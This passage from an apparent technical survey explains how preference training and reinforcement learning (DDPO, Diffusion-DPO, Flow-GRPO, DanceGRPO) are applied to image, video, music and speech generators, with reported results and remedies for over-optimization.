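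The worry that early intervention reduces a model's knowledge applies mostly to filtering. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, while the one trained on rewritten harmful text from the start answered 12.7%. The two models' averages over seven tests were close, at 36.1% and 37.2%. Adding documents can also lower scores. Tice and colleagues' models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored two to four points lower on general benchmarks, but the researchers had only one run of each kind and can't say how much of this was chance.

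Applying human preferences at the end of base training may be a reasonable compromise. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about well-behaved AI only in the final 1% of base training, they needed about a tenth as many as when they added them throughout. After post-training, the resulting model made bad choices only two percentage points more often than the one trained on such documents throughout. A developer can repeat a stage of that length on an existing base model almost as easily as a round of RLHF.

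## RLHF in image, video and audio generation

Image and video generators go through much the same stages as language models: pretraining, fine-tuning on a small set of selected examples, then training on people's preferences. However, their base models already respond to prompts, because pretraining pairs each image with a caption and so teaches the model to turn descriptions into pictures. Preference training therefore mainly makes the output look better and match the prompt more closely, and makes any words in it more legible.

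### From noise to a picture

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or flow models, a closely related type. Both start from random noise and remove it in steps. (They usually work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands into pixels.) To train a flow model, developers mix a real image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t = 1$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t = 0$ it is the clean image. The network sees the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$, and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise:

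$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert (x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

To generate an image, software starts from noise and takes small steps against the predicted velocity. Suppose one number in an image should be 0.8 and its starting noise is −0.4. The velocity is −1.2, so each of ten steps adds 0.12, and the value ends at 0.8. In practice, many images fit the prompt and the current mixture, so the network predicts an average over them. That average changes as the image takes shape, so generation needs many steps.

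Standard samplers for diffusion models also add a little fresh noise at every step, but those for flow models normally don't, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image. This later became an obstacle to training flow models with reinforcement learning.

### What each stage adds

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the full sequence for a model that both creates and edits images.

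| Stage | Training steps | Resolution in pixels | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 700,000 | 256 and 512 | Learn how text relates to images |
| Continual pretraining | 250,000 | 512 to 2,048 | Add fine detail and more editing |
| SFT | About 10,000 | 512 to 2,048 | Make images look better |
| RLHF | Not stated | Not stated | Follow human preferences |
| Distillation | Not stated | Not stated | Generate in 4 steps instead of 40 |

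SFT accounts for about 1% of the training steps before RLHF. It continues training on captioned images, but uses a strictly filtered and partly hand-picked set. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers of the first Qwen-Image wanted clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic images. While SFT teaches a language model to answer, it narrows the range of looks an image model produces. The developers' taste therefore shapes the model before anyone compares two outputs.

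The Qwen team also sorts the finished model's failures, including some that users report, by their likely cause. If the model lacks knowledge of a subject, the team adds pretraining data. If alignment is at fault, the team adjusts the rewards. If the model could draw the picture but misread the request, the team improves the prompt enhancer, a language model that expands short requests into detailed ones.

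The enhancer has its own reinforcement learning stage. It writes several versions of a prompt, a frozen image generator makes an image from each one, and the reward depends partly on how good the images are. This improves the images without changing the generator.

### Learning from choices between images

Three public datasets from 2023 supplied many of the early reward models.

| Dataset | Who judged | Size |
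|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators, who rated images for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web app | Over 500,000 choices from 35,000 prompts |
| Human Preference Dataset v2 | One annotator for each pair | 798,000 choices among 434,000 images |

The figures come from *ImageReward* (2023), *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) and *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). Developers still use PickScore, which was trained on the Pick-a-Pic dataset, and the HPS series, which includes Human Preference Score v2.

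As with text, reward models become outdated quickly when the generators improve. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that its reward model predicted 76.9% of choices on a new test set, an improvement of 17% over PickScore and 19% over HPSv2. The same team built the test, so this result may overstate the model's accuracy. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the model was 72.8% accurate, about the same as InstructGPT's reward models were at predicting labellers' choices.

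A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs doesn't show what happens when a generator trains against its scores. *HPSv3++* (2026) tests this more directly by training Qwen-Image twice with the same settings, once on HPSv3 and once on its successor. Twelve people saw the results for 100 prompts and preferred the images from the version trained on the successor 77.5% of the time.

Reward models have also grown. ByteDance's Seedream 2.0 used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption, for its reward model. According to *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the next version switched to vision-language models, which process images and text. It scaled them from 1 billion to over 20 billion parameters. In *RewardDance* (2025), reinforcement learning with a 26-billion-parameter reward model raised Seedream 3.0's score for matching the prompt from 74.1 to 84.8. For Seedance 1.0,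 a video model that animates a still image, the gain over SFT was 29% with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and 47% with the largest.

Some newer judges generate text before giving a score, as generative reward models for text do. *Think Before You Score* (2026) describes one built from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. It writes a rubric, checks the image against each item, and then gives a score. Its developers struggled to get good AI labels because scores from a single teacher model barely separated images of similar quality.

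### Each denoising step as an action

Reinforcement learning makes successful outputs more probable, which normally requires knowing their probability under the model. A language model computes this token by token, but for a diffusion model, the probability of an image is impractical to compute because many paths from noise lead to the same image.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by treating every denoising step as an action. Their method is called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. Only the final image gets a score, and every step on the way to it shares that score. A step draws from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts and whose width is fixed:

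$$\pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The probability of a random draw is easy to calculate. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one number, the distribution around that prediction has a width of 0.1, and the random draw gives 0.55. If the final image scores well, training moves the prediction towards 0.55. With a prediction of 0.51, the draw becomes about 1.05 times as likely as before, and this is the ratio that PPO clips.

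The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards. One came from a model trained on 176,000 human ratings to predict how beautiful an image is, which makes that experiment RLHF in the strict sense. Another used AI feedback. A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. DDPO reached higher rewards than fine-tuning the model on its own images, weighted by their scores. The model trained with DDPO also learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike, which the original model had never managed, so the ability must have carried over from other prompts.

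### Training on pairs of images

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues developed, applies DPO to image models. The DPO loss needs the probability of each output, so the method has to replace it with something a diffusion model can compute. As *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, it minimises an upper bound on the loss that breaks down into separate denoising steps. In simplified form, with $e(x)$ as a model's average error when it removes noise from image $x$, the loss is

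$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\kappa\,\big[(e_{\text{ref}}(x_w) - e_\theta(x_w)) - (e_{\text{ref}}(x_l) - e_\theta(x_l))\big]\Big)$$

where $x_w$ is the preferred image, $x_l$ the rejected one and $\kappa$ a constant that includes $\beta$. The model should become better than the reference at denoising preferred images, relative to rejected ones.

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after this training, using six automatic scores. The trained model won 62% of comparisons on average, ranging from 67% by PickScore to 54% by CLIP. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, so the gain in fidelity to the prompt was probably small. These rates don't show how often people would prefer the trained model's images.

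The contrast between images matters more for stronger models. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that imitating images from Pick-a-Pic improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made the newer SDXL worse, probably because SDXL's images were already better than the dataset's. Olmo 3 showed the same pattern in text.

Diffusion-DPO also shares a weakness with DPO, which is that the loss can fall while the model gets worse at reconstructing both images in a pair. Longer training can then produce oversaturated or distorted pictures. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) tries to prevent this with a safeguard on the updates.

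### Adding randomness to flow models

By 2025 flow models had become the dominant type, and DDPO didn't work on them directly. Their steps contain no randomness, so there is no convenient probability for PPO or GRPO to adjust. Exploration is also poor, since images can differ only through their starting noise.

Two teams solved this in May 2025, in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*. Both add fresh noise at each step and correct for it, so that the mixture of images at every stage stays the same as before. For a step of size $\delta$ towards the clean image, Flow-GRPO uses

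$$x_{t-\delta} = x_t - \delta\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{\delta}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The expression in round brackets equals the network's estimate of the original noise, so the correction removes a little extra old noise to make room for the new. Halfway through, at $t = 0.5$, the old noise has a weight of 0.50. With the paper's noise setting and a step of 0.1, the correction lowers this to 0.451 and the fresh noise has a size of 0.221. Independent noise adds up by squares, and $\sqrt{0.451^2 + 0.221^2}$ is again 0.50. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve, as in DDPO, and GRPO can compare a group of images for the same prompt.

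Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards.

| Goal | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right objects, counts, colours and positions (GenEval) | Object detector and rules | 63% | 95% |
| Legible text in the image | Character matching | 59% | 92% |
| Human preference | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

Only the last run is RLHF. The other two are the image counterpart of RLVR. Generating the training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast. The images looked worse but still showed which attempts were better.

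Xue and colleagues covered more models and added video. They report that DDPO had become unstable on large sets of prompts, while their method, DanceGRPO, trained on more than 10,000. Scores for HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, rose by 56% for visual quality and 181% for motion. The same reward model was used to train the model and to score it, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much better the videos looked to people. But human artists consistently preferred the trained models' output, on 240 prompts for images and 200 for each of two kinds of video.

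### Better odds or new abilities

The debate about whether reinforcement learning extends a language model's abilities also applies to image models. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before and after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval-style tasks. They counted an image as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of objects.

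For single objects, pairs, counting and colours, the original model could already produce at least one correct image for nearly every prompt. One image from the trained model did as well as the best of 4 to 10 from the original. Across every skill except position, using the same automatic judge to pick the best of eight images from the original model achieved about 90% of the improvement that training gave.

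The result was different for position, where the original model placed objects as requested in 16% of images and the trained model did so in 94%. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the original solved 89% of these prompts. With 32 attempts per prompt, it failed on 31 prompts, and the trained model succeeded on those 93% of the time. The original could often draw both objects but rarely arranged them correctly, which suggests that the failures shared one fault and that successes on other prompts helped to correct it.

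This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select from existing outputs, although it comes from one model and a reward that a program computes. A preference score such as PickScore has no clear threshold between right and wrong, so the same count is not possible for RLHF.

### Preference stages in recent systems

The first Qwen-Image model is trained with SFT, then with DPO on a relatively large scale because DPO takes less compute, and finally with a small GRPO stage for refinement. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO on broad, general prompts and GRPO on a compact set of prompts for text in images, from short slogans to product labels, in Chinese and English.

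Qwen-Image-2.0 is trained with a form of GRPO that uses five reward models, each trained on a separate set of human preferences. Three score new images for beauty, match with the prompt and portrait quality. The other two score edits, one for following the instruction and one for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. With only the first, a model could redraw the whole picture to satisfy the instruction, and with only the second, it could change nothing. The team adjusts the weight of each reward during training so that none dominates.

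The Qwen report shows the effect of this stage through pairs of images, with better texture and realism after RLHF, but gives no win rate. It is also unclear how much of the effect carries over to the fast four-step version, because the text says the model before RLHF was the teacher for distillation, while the sample images compare the student with the model after RLHF.

Preference training for video has improved how clips look and move more than how well they match the prompt. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), RLHF improved the overall result of human comparisons by 31%, and a prompt enhancer added another 20%. Visual quality and motion gained most. Prompt match improved only modestly, which the developers blame on an inaccurate reward model. Xue and colleagues had run into the same weakness and dropped their reward for prompt match because it was too unstable.

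Models that generate sound along with the picture need still more rewards. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) uses eight rewards, grouped into video, audio and the synchrony between them, in the reinforcement learning stage that follows SFT. The synchrony scores count towards both the video and audio parts of the model, since either could cause a mismatch.

*Helios* (2026), a model for long videos, leaves out reinforcement learning because weighting its distillation loss by a motion score lowered video quality and caused severe flickering. This experiment tested one simple method with one reward, so it is weak evidence against RLHF for video in general.

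### Music and speech

Google's MusicLM generates music as a sequence of tokens, so RLHF works on it much as it does on text. *MusicRL* (2024) compares two rewards for fine-tuning MusicLM: automatic scores for sound quality and match with the prompt, and a reward learned from users' choices. Leaving out ties, listeners preferred the model trained on automatic scores to the original MusicLM 83% of the time, and the model trained on the learned reward 74% of the time. Training on automatic scores and then on human feedback worked best, producing a model that listeners preferred to every alternative more than 62% of the time.

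The human feedback added something the automatic scores had missed. According to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), sound quality and match with the prompt explain only part of what listeners like.

Speech models increasingly use flow matching and face the same lack of randomness as image models. Liu and colleagues describe F5R-TTS, a 2025 text-to-speech model whose network predicts a range of velocities instead of a single one. This makes GRPO possible but requires retraining the pretrained model, whereas Flow-GRPO's correction works on an existing model as it is.

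### Pictures that score well and look wrong

Over-optimization is often easy to see in images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes visual models as more prone to it than language models. When Black and colleagues trained a model to make beautiful images, its natural-looking photographs turned into artistic drawings. When they trained for images that matched the prompt, nearly everything became cartoon-like. Perhaps scenes such as animals playing chess are usually cartoons in the pretraining data, or perhaps the judge recognised simple drawings more easily.

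Xue and colleagues found that training with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward gave images an unnatural, "oily" look. In their results for the image model FLUX, other qualities also suffered, and adding CLIP to the reward helped.

| FLUX version | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

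Training on the combined reward produced a smaller HPS gain, but the model now beat the original on all three measures, including GenEval, which neither run had used in training.

A KL penalty is the other main remedy. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, training on GenEval reached 95% with or without the penalty, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would, because with enough training the penalised model reached the same reward and kept its image quality. Gao and colleagues had found no such benefit for text.

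The run on PickScore without the KL penalty failed in another way. Image quality held up, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Quality scores don't reveal this because each score is computed from a single image. That may also be why Xue and colleagues, who mainly compared scores, saw little difference when they left out the penalty.

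Zhang and Liu show that the penalty can prevent useful changes as well as harmful ones. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the original model draws a toy, which the automatic judge rejects. The model kept drawing toys when trained with the penalty. When trained without it, the model learned to draw the animal, but every picture took on the same pale background. Training without the penalty also reduced success on "a white sandwich" from 28% to 3%, while training with it raised success to 84%.

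Even with the penalty, images for the same prompt became about a third less varied. Some of this drop came from mistakes disappearing, as with Olmo 3's wrong programs, but correct pictures of two objects side by side also came to share one standard layout.
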